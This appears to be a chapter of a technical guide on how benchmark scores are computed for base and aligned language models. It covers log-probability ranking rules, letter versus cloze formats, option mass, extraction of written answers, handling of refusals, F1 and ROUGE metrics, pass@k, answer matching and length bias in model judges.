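Option scoring always yields an answer from the list, takes little computing time and works for a base model that can't follow instructions. Scoring the written reply instead evaluates what a user would see. The two methods can disagree, and how often they do may differ between an aligned model and its base model. The choice of method can therefore change the measured effect of alignment, and sometimes whether alignment appears to help or hurt.

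### Ranking the options by probability

The probability of an option with several tokens is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Evaluators work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For an option *a* with *m* tokens after a prompt *x*:

log P(a | x) = log p(a₁ | x) + log p(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log p(aₘ | x, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

One pass through the model gives every term, as Biderman and colleagues explain, because the model predicts the next token at each position of its input. Evaluators then rank the options by one of four rules:

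- Sum: log P(a | x)
- Per-token average: log P(a | x) / number of tokens in *a*
- Per-character average: log P(a | x) / number of characters in *a*
- Correction by the unconditional probability: log P(a | x) − log P(a | u), where *u* is a short prompt without the question, such as "Answer:"

Summing the log-probabilities of an option's tokens favours short options, because each extra token adds a negative number. Averaging them removes that penalty but can favour long options, since the last tokens of a familiar phrase are nearly certain once the phrase has begun. The per-token average also depends on how a model's vocabulary splits words. A base model and its aligned version usually share a vocabulary, so this matters less when comparing them than when comparing unrelated models.

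Suppose option 1 has 2 tokens and 12 characters, and option 2 has 4 tokens and 16 characters. Their total log-probabilities are −4 and −6 with the question, and −5 and −12 without it.

| Rule | Option 1 | Option 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −4 | −6 | Option 1 |
| Per-token average | −4 / 2 = −2 | −6 / 4 = −1.5 | Option 2 |
| Per-character average | −4 / 12 = −0.33 | −6 / 16 = −0.38 | Option 1 |
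| Correction | −4 − (−5) = +1 | −6 − (−12) = +6 | Option 2 |

Adding the question makes option 1 about 2.7 times (e¹) as probable and option 2 about 400 times (e⁶) as probable. Option 2 is still the less probable string because it was much less probable than option 1 without the question.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) presents the argument for the correction. One of its examples asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, so "bathtub" gets much of the probability for the right idea even though it isn't an option. "Whirlpool bath" gets little because few people write it. Dividing an option's probability given the question by its probability without the question removes the penalty for rare wording. The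 method is similar to Zhao and colleagues' division by the scores for "N/A", but it also works when every question has different options.

The correction doesn't always help. The table gives zero-shot accuracy for the largest GPT-3 model. Its first column of scores comes from a control that picks the option with the highest probability when the question is left out.

| Dataset (Holtzman and colleagues) | Options | No question | Sum | Per-token average | Correction |
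|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 4 | 10.6% | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 16.3% | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| ARC-Easy | 4 | 36.2% | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 43.5% | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

The control suggests why the correction works better on some datasets than others. On OpenBookQA, the control scores far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the right answers tend to be the rarer strings, and the correction helps a lot. On HellaSwag, it scores far above 25%, so the wording of an option is a clue to the answer, and the correction removes that clue. This explanation doesn't cover every dataset tested, but the control takes little compute and is worth running.

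An evaluator who picked the scoring rule after seeing the results could change the HellaSwag score by more than 20 points. Evaluators should fix the rule for each dataset in advance and apply it to both models.

### Letters or full answers

An evaluator can present the same question to the model in two formats. In the *letter format*, the prompt lists the options and the scorer compares the probabilities the model assigns to their letters. Here is an invented item.

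```
Question: Which gas do plants take in to make sugar?
 A. oxygen
 B. carbon dioxide
 C. helium
 D. nitrogen
Answer:
```

In the *cloze format*, the prompt leaves the options out, and the scorer compares the probabilities of the full answers, such as "carbon dioxide".

```
Question: Which gas do plants take in to make sugar?
Answer:
```

The four ranking rules matter mainly for the cloze format, since each answer letter in the multiple-choice format is normally a single token. Cloze suits a base model because the answer continues the text. But the model can't compare the options, and an option like "none of the above" makes no sense without the others.

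The letter format also requires the model to connect its answer to a symbol and produce that symbol. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) showed in *OLMES* that weak models lack this skill. They tested 15 base models with five solved examples per prompt. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest models were near chance with letters but above chance with cloze. The strongest, Llama 3 70B, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with cloze. The same contrast explains why the ARC-Challenge scores of Mistral 7B and Falcon-7B moved in opposite directions when Biderman and colleagues changed the prompt style from cloze to letters.

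Gu and colleagues also tracked one model, OLMo-7B-0424, through its pretraining. Its MMLU score with letters stayed at chance for roughly the first 400 billion tokens, while its cloze score was already above chance. The letter score then rose past the cloze score, which levelled off. A model that scores at chance with letters may therefore have learned a fair number of the answers.

OLMES, the evaluation standard that Gu and colleagues propose, has evaluators run both the multiple-choice and cloze formats and report the higher score. It also fixes how cloze answers are ranked on each dataset. ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA use the log-probability corrected for the answer's unconditional probability, five other datasets including MMLU and HellaSwag use the per-character average, and BoolQ and WinoGrande use the plain sum. These fixed rules lower scores by about a point at most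 compared with picking the best rule for each model.

Taking the better format is a sensible way to compare base models of very different strength. In a comparison before and after alignment, though, it can score the two models in different formats. Some invented scores show the effect:

| Format | Base model | Aligned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze | 45% | 46% | +1 |
| Letters | 27% | 62% | +35 |
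| Better of the two | 45% | 62% | +17 |

The +17 reflects both a change in format and whatever else alignment changed. The first two rows are more informative. They show that the aligned model has learned to use letters, but give little sign that it knows more science. Gu and colleagues designed OLMES for base models and leave the evaluation of later tuning to future work, so the problem comes from applying their rule to aligned models rather than from the rule itself. Evaluators who apply it this way should publish results in both formats for both models.

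### When an aligned model begins with other words

Letter scoring uses the probabilities only at the position directly after the prompt. After "Answer:", a base model will often continue with an answer. An aligned model may begin its reply with "Sure" or "The correct answer is", so the letter comes several tokens later. This fits Lambert's description of instruction tuning as teaching format and preference training as largely about style. Alignment also tends to narrow the range of likely outputs, which would leave even less probability for an opening the model doesn't favour.

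In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how misleading it is to score a model by its most probable first letter. They gave six aligned models the MMLU questions zero-shot, with an instruction to reply with only a single letter, and compared the most probable letter at the first position with the choice in the written reply.

| Aligned model (Wang and colleagues) | Choices that differ | Accuracy, written reply | Accuracy, first token |
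|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Two scoring methods can produce similar accuracies while disagreeing on many individual questions. For Mistral v0.1, the methods disagreed on about one question in seven, but their accuracies were within a percentage point. On survey questions about public issues, the mismatch for Llama 2 7B Chat reached 66.2%, partly because of refusals.

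In *Look at the Text* (2024), Wang, Hu and colleagues, largely the same team, found a worse mismatch. Gemma 7B's first-token choice differed from its written answer on 56.8% of MMLU questions, and its accuracy was 30.2% when scored by first token and 50.8% when scored by written answer. Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", so the answer letter was the third token. Scoring the third token instead made its choices slightly more stable, but they were still less stable than its written answers.

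These models are now old and small, so their rates are out of date, but the problem persists in newer models. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's most probable first token was a valid answer letter on only 9.5% of MMLU questions. The paper also points out that a valid letter can mislead, since a reply that starts with "A" may continue "A possible answer could be C".

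#### The mismatch can also be worse for the base model

*Beyond Probabilities* (Lyu, Wu and Aji, 2024) tested option scoring on base and aligned models and mostly found that it matched written answers better for the aligned ones. The prompt ended with "The correct answer is", which leaves an aligned model less room for a preamble. On MMLU, the letter choice matched the written choice more often after alignment in four of five pairs. Agreement rose from 59.1% to 76.2% for Llama 2 13B, but fell from 43.5% to 39.2% for Mistral 7B, the only exception. Part of the reason for the overall pattern may be that a base model's free text is harder to interpret as a choice.

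Their scores also show how much the scoring method affects the comparison between base and aligned models. The table gives the change in accuracy from the base model to its aligned version, calculated from their zero-shot results. "Full option" means that the scorer ranked whole options by probability.

| Model pair (Lyu and colleagues) | MMLU, written | MMLU, letter | MMLU, full option | TruthfulQA, written | TruthfulQA, letter | TruthfulQA, full option |
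|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −5.6 | −2.3 | −6.2 | −8.7 | −5.1 | −3.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | +7.4 | +9.5 | +4.7 | +39.2 | +12.6 | −0.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | +5.3 | +3.9 | +0.9 | −3.5 | −2.9 | +0.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | −2.5 | −3.5 | −4.1 | −1.4 | −16.4 | +4.4 |

On MMLU, the three scoring methods lead to the same conclusion about whether alignment helped these models. On TruthfulQA, whether alignment appears to help or hurt depends on the scoring method for every Llama 2 pair. For the 70-billion-parameter model, an evaluator could report that alignment lowered the score a lot, lowered it negligibly or raised it.

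The absolute scores call for some caution. Lyu and colleagues report a letter score of 38.5% for the base Mistral 7B on MMLU, whereas Biderman and colleagues got 58.6% zero-shot with a standard letter prompt. The weights are the same, so the 20-point gap probably comes from the prompt or from how the scorer handled spaces before the letters.

No scoring method is best in every case. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared five ways of getting a model's choice, including ratings and text similarity, on questions about irony, metaphor and similar uses of language. Letter scoring was best for three of the four models. For the fourth, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, written replies were best, and even full-option scoring beat letter scoring. The ranking of methods is uncertain because each kind of language use had only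 20 to 40 items, but the methods clearly disagreed.

### Checking how much probability the options hold

Option scoring hides this problem. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's top token was an answer letter on only 9.5% of MMLU questions, but Cappelletti and colleagues measured its accuracy at 63.1% with ordinary option scoring. This method compares only the letters' probabilities, so it returns a choice even when all of them are improbable.

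To fix this, they began the model's reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and read the probabilities after it. The top token was then a letter on 99.3% of questions, and accuracy by option scoring rose to 68.4%. Accuracy with the same opening but no restriction to the letters was 64.0%. The two figures should almost match if the top token is nearly always a letter, so the measurements must have differed in some detail, such as whether a letter with a space before it counted. The opening also reduced calibration error from 0.206 to 0.129. Some of the poor calibration reported for chat models may therefore come from reading the probabilities at the wrong position.

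Even with an answer opening, only 41.2% of first tokens from Phi-4, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model, were valid, up from 10.7% without one. Adding "Please answer only with" and the list of options to the prompt was even less reliable. It raised Gemma 2 9B's MMLU score from 33.9% to 70.2%, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's ARC-Easy score from 90.2% to 78.7%.

#### Option mass

In September 2026, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, proposed a diagnostic that needs no answer key. *Option mass* is the share of next-token probability that falls on the permitted options:

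μ(c) = Σ p(t | c), over the distinct first tokens *t* of the options

Here *c* is everything before the reply, including the chat template. Many scorers *renormalise* by dividing each option's probability by the options' total, the option mass, so that the results add up to 1. The results then no longer show how large the option mass was.

Guo and colleagues studied a prompt with two competing instructions. The prompt quotes a reading question that ends with a request for A, B, C or D. It then tells the model to forecast how many of a hundred readers would answer correctly after seeing only a short note about the passage, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On one item, the aligned Qwen3-4B put nearly all its probability on answering the quoted question instead of making the forecast.

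| First token | Probability | Share after renormalising over the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| "A" | about 1.0 | excluded |
| "5", which begins "50" | 5.27 × 10⁻¹² | 98.3% |
| First tokens of the other four forecasts, together | 0.09 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7% |

After renormalising, the model appears 98% sure of "50". That figure rests on about five parts in a trillion of its probability.

Guo and colleagues tested nine aligned models on 64 items, with and without the opening "Out of 100 such readers, about". They treat a median option mass below 0.5 as a failed reading, because it means that on at least half of the items most of the probability is outside the options. This threshold is a convention, and 0.45 isn't very different from 0.55, but most of the failures they found were far below it.

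| Aligned model (Guo and colleagues) | Median option mass | With answer opening |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.999 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | over 0.999 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | over 0.999 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.004 | 0.999 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0003 | 0.994 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.0006 | 0.933 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.991 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.0001 | 0.532 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.390 | 0.888 |

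All nine medians began below the floor and ended above it. To see whether the forecasts also improved, the researchers compared them with what a reader did on 240 passages. Averaged over the three smaller Qwen3 models, AUROC rose from 0.493, which is no better than chance, to 0.615 (95% interval for the gain, 0.045 to 0.199). The forecasts were still poor as probabilities, with a squared error slightly worse than that of always forecasting 50%.

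This AUC scores forecasts of someone else's success, so it doesn't directly measure accuracy on MMLU. None of the nine models is a base model. The diagnostic applies to ordinary benchmarks more readily than the size of the gain does.

The ranking can be right even when the option mass is tiny. In a related test, Qwen3-4B had to answer the quoted questions itself. When the scorer used letters with a leading space, the median mass on items whose notes gave the answer was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, yet 97.5% of the choices on those items were right. Without the space, the mass was close to 1 and accuracy was 98.3%. Low mass is a reason to repair the prompt and score again to see whether the problem mattered.

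Spacing and tokenization also cause scoring failures. The chat templates of Mistral and Falcon left out a space before the reply, so the models' most probable first token was often blank. Guo and colleagues checked the vocabularies of eleven models, and in all of them the options " (A)" and " (B)" began with the same token, which makes their first-token scores identical. An evaluator should print the end of the full prompt and the first token of each option before trusting any score.

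### Reading a written answer

When a model writes out its answer, the difficulty lies in extracting its choice from the text. Wang, Ma and colleagues compared several extractors with human labels on replies to their survey questions. String matching agreed with the labels 55% of the time. A Mistral model with four examples in its prompt reached 72%, and the same model reached 99% after fine-tuning on 1,000 labelled replies. Survey replies contain many refusals and hedges, so string matching should do better on plain exam questions. But extraction errors bias the comparison if they are more common for one of the two models, and a base model's rambling replies are likely to cause them. Evaluators should check about a hundred extracted choices from each model by hand.

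Researchers disagree about which scoring method gives steadier results. *Look at the Text* altered MMLU questions with typos, swapped words and reordered options. The written choices of Gemma and Llama 2 changed less than their first-token choices did. Mistral's written and first-token choices rarely disagreed, and there was little difference in how much they changed. Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, found the opposite when they varied the persona given to the model in the prompt. Across personas, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an average standard deviation of 0.013 with option scoring and 0.020 with written replies. Some of that gap may be due to the slight random sampling used for the written replies, which option scoring doesn't involve.

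#### Refusals and unreadable replies

Option scoring cannot record a refusal. Llama 2 7B Chat refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject when Wang, Ma and colleagues had it answer in free text, but first-token scoring still recorded a letter for each question. Those letters may be evidence of what the model has learned, but a user would have received refusals instead, so whether the letters should count depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

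When a model writes out its answers, the evaluator must decide how to score non-answers. Suppose a base model gets 580 of 1,000 four-option questions right by option scoring. Its aligned version, which writes its answers, gets 600 right and 250 wrong, refuses 100, and gives 50 replies that the extractor can't parse.

| Treatment of the 150 non-answers | Aligned model's score | Gain over the base model |
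|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 600 / 1,000 = 60.0% | +2.0 |
| Give each the credit of a random guess | 637.5 / 1,000 = 63.8% | +5.8 |
| Leave them out | 600 / 850 = 70.6% | +12.6 |

Leaving non-answers out of the score inflates the accuracy of a model that refuses hard questions. The main score should count them as wrong, because the user got no answer. A second score that gives non-answers the credit expected from random guessing is useful when the comparison model was evaluated by option scoring, which always selects an option.

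Evaluators should report separate rates for refusals and unreadable replies. A refusal is the model's behavior, while an unreadable reply may come from a fault in the extractor, which the evaluator should try to fix first. The annotators for *Look at the Text* also separated refusals from "I don't know" and from claims that no option was correct. Where "can't tell" is a permitted option, as in BBQ, choosing it is an ordinary answer, not a refusal.

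### Accuracy, macro-F1 and chance

Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly. It can mislead when one label is much more common than the others, as in BoolQ. Holtzman and colleagues ran a control that ignores the question, so a given model always picks the same word. The control scored 62.2% with some sizes of GPT-3 and 37.8% with others, so one word is the correct answer to 62.2% of the questions. The largest GPT-3 scored 62.5% by the sum rule, only 0.3 points better than always choosing that word, though 12.5 points better than random guessing.

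*Macro-F1* exposes this. For each label *k*, precision Pₖ is the share of the model's *k* answers that are right, and recall Rₖ is the share of the true *k* items that the model finds. With *K* labels:

macro-F1 = (1 / K) · Σ 2PₖRₖ / (Pₖ + Rₖ)

A model that always gives BoolQ's more common answer has a precision of 0.622 and a recall of 1 on that label, for an F1 of 0.767. Its F1 on the other label is 0, which makes its macro-F1 (the average of the two) 0.38, although its accuracy is 62.2%. A non-answer lowers recall for the true label but does not count as a prediction of any other label.

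Macro-F1 suits tasks whose labels have a fixed meaning, such as entailment or sentiment. Accuracy is enough for a multiple-choice exam, where the letter "B" has no meaning of its own. Recall for each letter is still worth checking, since large differences between letters can indicate a preference for a position or label bias from the examples in the prompt.

Every accuracy also needs its chance level beside it. With *k* options, guessing gives 1/*k*: 50% for BoolQ, 25% for MMLU and 20% for CommonsenseQA. ARC has a few questions with three or five options, so its chance level is the average of 1/*k* over the questions. To compare datasets, an evaluator can rescale:

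(accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline for a classification task should be the accuracy of random guessing or of always giving the most common label, whichever is higher. On BoolQ, GPT-3's accuracy of 62.5% achieves 25% of the possible improvement over random guessing, but less than 1% of the possible improvement over always giving the most common label.

### Choosing a route for a base model and its aligned version

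To measure what users will get, both models should write their answers, with the same extractor and the same treatment of non-answers. A model that reasons before it answers should also write its answer, since scoring the options at the first token would cut the reasoning off. Written answers may also be the only possibility for a commercial model because, as Biderman and colleagues note, many developers' APIs don't provide the probabilities that option scoring needs.

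If the question is whether alignment changed what the model knows, option scoring is the better start, and the evaluator can proceed as follows.

1. Fix the cloze ranking rule for each dataset, then score both models in the letter and cloze formats. In the letter format, end the base model's prompt with an answer opening such as "The correct option is:", and put the same words at the start of the aligned model's reply.
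2. Record the median option mass for the letters. The 0.5 floor doesn't apply to cloze, where a low mass is normal because the model could word the right answer in many ways.
3. If both models reach 0.5 and the base model is clearly above chance, use the letter scores as the main result.
4. If the base model is near chance with letters, use the cloze scores for both models. Report the letter scores beside them as evidence of how well each model handles the format.
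5. If either model stays below 0.5 even with the opening, have both write their answers to the letter questions, with one solved example so that the base model knows where to stop.
6. Whichever route supplies the main result, run the other on a few hundred of the same questions. If the routes disagree about whether alignment helped, report both results and leave the direction of the effect open.

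## Scoring generation tasks

A correct free-text answer can take many forms, and a scorer has to recognise them. Biderman and colleagues call this the "Key Problem" of evaluating language models, because the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. Scoring methods range from strict string comparison to having another model pick the better answer. Strict methods reject good answers with unexpected wording, while more permissive ones introduce biases. Aligned models and base models tend to word their answers differently, so the choice of method can determine which scores higher.

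### Exact match and token F1

*Exact match* gives an answer 1 if it is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. *Token F1* gives partial credit for shared words:

precision P = shared tokens / tokens in the answer

recall R = shared tokens / tokens in the reference

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Before either calculation, scorers usually convert both texts to lower case and remove punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", as in the evaluation for *BOS Summary* (2026). If a question has several references, they use the one that gives the highest score.

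A DROP item that Ouyang and colleagues print as an example shows how a reply's length affects these scores. The passage breaks down a city's population by age, and the question is which age group had the second most people. The reference is "25 to 44". Suppose a model replies "The second largest age group was 25 to 44." This scores 0 on exact match. After normalisation the reply has eight tokens, including all three in the reference, so precision is 3/8, recall is 1 and F1 is 6/11, or 0.545.

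| Answer | Correct? | Exact match | Precision | Recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 44 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The second largest age group was 25 to 44. | Yes | 0 | 3/8 | 1 | 0.545 |
| Ages twenty-five to forty-four | Yes | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.286 |
| 18 to 24 | No | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.333 |

The wrong answer shares the word "to" with the reference, which is enough to beat the correct answer with its numbers written out.

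When an answer of *n* tokens contains the whole reference of *r* tokens, F1 is 2r / (n + r), so answering in a full sentence lowers the score most when the reference is short. An eight-word answer that contains a one-word reference scores 0.22.

This matters when comparing a model before and after alignment because alignment training teaches models to reply in full sentences, while a base model that has seen one short example often copies its form. Suppose the base model gets 60% of questions right with bare answers, and the aligned model gets 90% right with sentences like the one above. If wrong answers share no words with the references, the base model's F1 score is 60 and the aligned model's is 49. F1 falls by 11 points after alignment, although the share of correct answers rises by 30 points.

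Real answers show a similar penalty. For *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023), annotators checked 1,200 answers from four instruction-tuned models and judged 961 correct. Exact match accepted only 22% of the correct answers. The correct answers had an average F1 of 0.45, and 448 of them scored 0.3 or less, most often because the answer contained more than the reference.

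The InstructGPT results on DROP fit this explanation. The largest InstructGPT had a zero-shot F1 of 15.2, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3. With four solved examples in the prompt, the scores were 33.3 and 35.3, so most of the gap disappeared. The examples show how short an answer should be, but they may also help the model with the reasoning, and F1 can't separate the two effects.

An evaluator can reduce the penalty by asking for a short answer. *Chain-of-Questions Training with Latent Answers for Robust Multistep Question Answering* (2023) used a GPT-3.5 prompt with instructions to keep the final answer concise and not to repeat the question. Without those instructions, the model's zero-shot F1 fell by more than 10% on DROP and on HotpotQA, another question-answering test.

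Another remedy is to report recall alone, which ignores extra words. In the study of 1,200 answers, recall averaged 0.85 for correct answers and 0.23 for incorrect ones, so it separated them much better than exact match did. But a model that lists every age group in the passage also gets a recall of 1, so recall is reliable only if someone checks that neither model is scoring higher by writing more.

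### Where the scorer stops reading

The rule for where a generation ends can also change its score. Ouyang and colleagues cut every sampled output at the first newline. This helps with a base model because it removes the next question the model invents after its answer. An aligned model may instead write "The second largest group is:" and put "25 to 44" on the next line. Cutting at the newline then discards the answer, so F1 is 0 instead of the partial credit the full output would earn.

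Other stop rules can hurt base models. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* post on DROP reports that most models on the company's public ranking of open models had a DROP F1 below 10 out of 100. The scorer ended each output at the first full stop, which turned an answer of 12.25 into 12, and no model got a decimal answer right. The rule also let a good model continue past its answer into a new passage in the style of the examples, adding irrelevant words until it reached a full stop. Separately, the normalisation failed to recognise a number followed by a line break. When Hugging Face cut the saved outputs at the first newline instead, DROP scores agreed well with the models' other results. This couldn't restore decimals that had already been cut off, so the company removed DROP from the ranking.

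A limit on answer length has similar effects. *Fewer Tokens, More Answers* (2026) tested a model on 400 questions about driving scenes, with at most 256 tokens per answer. Further training with verifiable rewards raised accuracy from 55.5% to 63.75%. Before that training, 87 replies had no readable answer, and all 87 had hit the limit. Most of the gain came from replies that now finished within the limit, since 33 of the 39 questions that the model newly got right had previously had an unreadable reply.

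A single stop rule may not be fair to both the base model and the aligned model. A sensible approach is to stop the base model when it starts a new question, let the aligned model end its own turn, and report how many outputs from each reach the length limit.

### BLEU and ROUGE-L

Translations and summaries are too long for exact match, so researchers often compare runs of words. *BLEU*, the traditional metric for translation, is

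BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

where pₙ is the share of the output's *n*-token runs that also occur in the reference, with a cap on credit for repeats. BP is a penalty for brevity. It equals 1 if the output is longer than the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where *r* and *c* are the lengths of reference and output. Evaluators normally pool the counts over a whole test set, since a single sentence may contain no matching run of four tokens and would then get 0. The bare answer "25 to 44" doesn't even have four tokens.

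*ROUGE-L*, a common metric for summaries, uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. Precision is the length of the LCS divided by the length of the output, recall is the length of the LCS divided by the length of the reference, and the two are combined as in token F1. Unlike token F1, ROUGE-L depends on word order. If the reference is "25 to 44", the answer "44 to 25" has a token F1 of 1 but a ROUGE-L of 0.333.

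Both metrics reward wording close to the reference, but similar wording doesn't reliably indicate similar meaning. The following example uses the reference "The ferry will not run on Tuesday because of pier repairs", with articles and punctuation removed as before.

| Summary | Faithful? | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Pier repairs have cancelled Tuesday's ferry. | Yes | 0.25 |
| The ferry will run on Tuesday because of pier repairs. | No | 0.95 |

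Leaving out "not" reverses a sentence's meaning but barely lowers its word-overlap score. *ENGRAM* (2025), which tests the memory of conversational systems, therefore relies mainly on a model grader and uses word overlap as a secondary measure.

For short answers, *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (2021) found that ROUGE-L and token F1 correlated about equally with human judgement, while BLEU correlated much less. BLEU scores are also hard to reproduce because papers often leave out the settings, as Biderman and colleagues note. The table of InstructGPT results lists identical ROUGE-L scores for two different summary datasets, for all twelve models, so at least one row is probably a copying error.

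Reference-based metrics remain useful for spotting a collapse, such as when a model starts translating into the wrong language. But a drop of two or three points after alignment may only mean that the model has moved away from the style of the references.

### Running the code, checking the constraint

A program can sometimes test whether an answer works without comparing its wording with anything. HumanEval gives the model the start of a Python function and a description, and the scorer runs the finished function on a set of tests. The answer passes only if it passes every test. If *c* of *n* sampled answers pass, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* tries would pass is

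pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With 5 passes in 20 samples, pass@1 is 25% and pass@5 is 81%. A user who asks once gets the pass@1 rate.

Running generated code against tests accepts any solution that works, but it also passes faulty code if no test reaches the fault. Correct code fails if the scorer can't find it in the output, which is more likely when an aligned model surrounds it with explanation or a base model keeps writing after the function ends. The suite also has only 164 problems, so the standard error is 3.9 points at a pass rate of 50%. Biderman and colleagues warn that sampling again could erase the small gains that developers advertise.

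Constraint checks, such as those in IFEval, are equally mechanical, and the IFBench experiments showed that a model can pass them with a useless answer. Mathematics checkers fall in between. Their failures on LaTeX and disagreements on Math-500 show that whether two formulas count as equivalent depends on the checker.

### Matching answers to a reference with a model

A language model may be able to recognise a correct answer when no other program can. In *answer matching*, the tested model receives only the question and replies freely. A second model then receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and checks whether the reply means the same as the reference. It would accept both of the correct sentences about the age group, even though token F1 penalised them.

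In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue for replacing multiple choice with answer matching. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to pick the right option without seeing the question. They trained it on a benchmark's training set, or on half of the test questions if the benchmark had no training set, and tested it on questions not used in training.

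| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy without the question |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, version 2 | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of HellaSwag | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |

Wrong options differ from right ones in ways that a model can learn, as Holtzman and colleagues' no-question control suggested for HellaSwag. Relative to chance, the options alone reveal the right answer more often in MMLU-Pro, whose extra wrong options came from GPT-4 Turbo, than in MMLU. Without fine-tuning, the same Qwen model got 23% on MMLU-Pro without seeing the questions. These results don't prove that a model uses such clues when it also sees the question, but part of a multiple-choice score may reflect skill at comparing options, which isn't needed to answer an open question.

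#### Agreement with human graders

Chandak and colleagues measured how well each method agreed with a trusted verdict on free-form answers, using Scott's π. This statistic subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On the hardest MATH problems, where a rule-based checker supplied the verdict, the results for Qwen2.5-7B's answers were:

| Scoring method | Scott's π |
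|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 with the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 without the reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

A 1.7-billion-parameter model with the reference answer judged correctness better than a 671-billion-parameter model without it.

For MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, people graded 800 answers from four leading models of the time by comparing each with a reference answer, because few people could check graduate-level science unaided. With the reference, even Qwen3-4B agreed with the human graders nearly as well as they agreed with each other. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini did worse without it, and over 80% of their errors were accepting wrong answers. The high agreement shows that models can match answers to a reference as people do, but it doesn't show whether the reference is correct.

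#### Changes in the rankings

The scoring method also changed which models ranked highest. When models had to answer without options, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably in the MMLU-Pro rankings, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. Small commercial chat models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, rose. Chandak and colleagues suggest that their developers had optimised them for conversation. If so, multiple choice may understate what alignment adds, but they compared different finished models rather than models before and after alignment. Scores on GPQA-Diamond also fell by more than 20% across the models, so a benchmark that looks saturated with options may still leave room for improvement without them.

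Answer matching costs no more than multiple choice with written replies, because models write longer replies when given options. It needs questions that have one correct answer and make sense without the options. Fewer than half of the items met that condition, and those that did leaned towards science and mathematics. The method has no obvious use for summaries or translations, which have no single right answer. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher with a vague reply or several answers at once.

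*SanSi* (2026) handles that last risk with separate labels for "partial" and "hedged" answers. Its checks on the grader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, are easy to copy. The grader accepted all 9,144 answers that matched a reference exactly and rejected all 499 that the researchers had paired with the wrong question. When they reworded its instructions, it gave 97.4% of 500 answers the same label. These checks catch a broken grader but are weak evidence of how well it labels borderline answers, so someone still has to read a sample of those.

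### Win rates from a model judge

Requests for advice or a poem have no reference answer that settles the matter, so evaluators ask a model judge for a preference. A judge can grade a single answer, as in MT-Bench, or choose between two. AlpacaEval does the latter. For each of its 805 instructions, GPT-4 Turbo sees one answer from the tested model and one from a fixed baseline, and gives the probability *f* that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average:

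win rate = 100 · mean of *f* over all instructions

A model compared with itself gets 50%. Responses score higher when they have qualities the judge likes, some of which may have little to do with the request.

#### Length

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how much the judge's scores favored long answers. They compared the baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, against its own ordinary answers. Its win rate was 22.9% when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they told it to be as detailed as possible.

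Their correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(win) = logistic( model + φ · tanh(Δ / s) + instruction )

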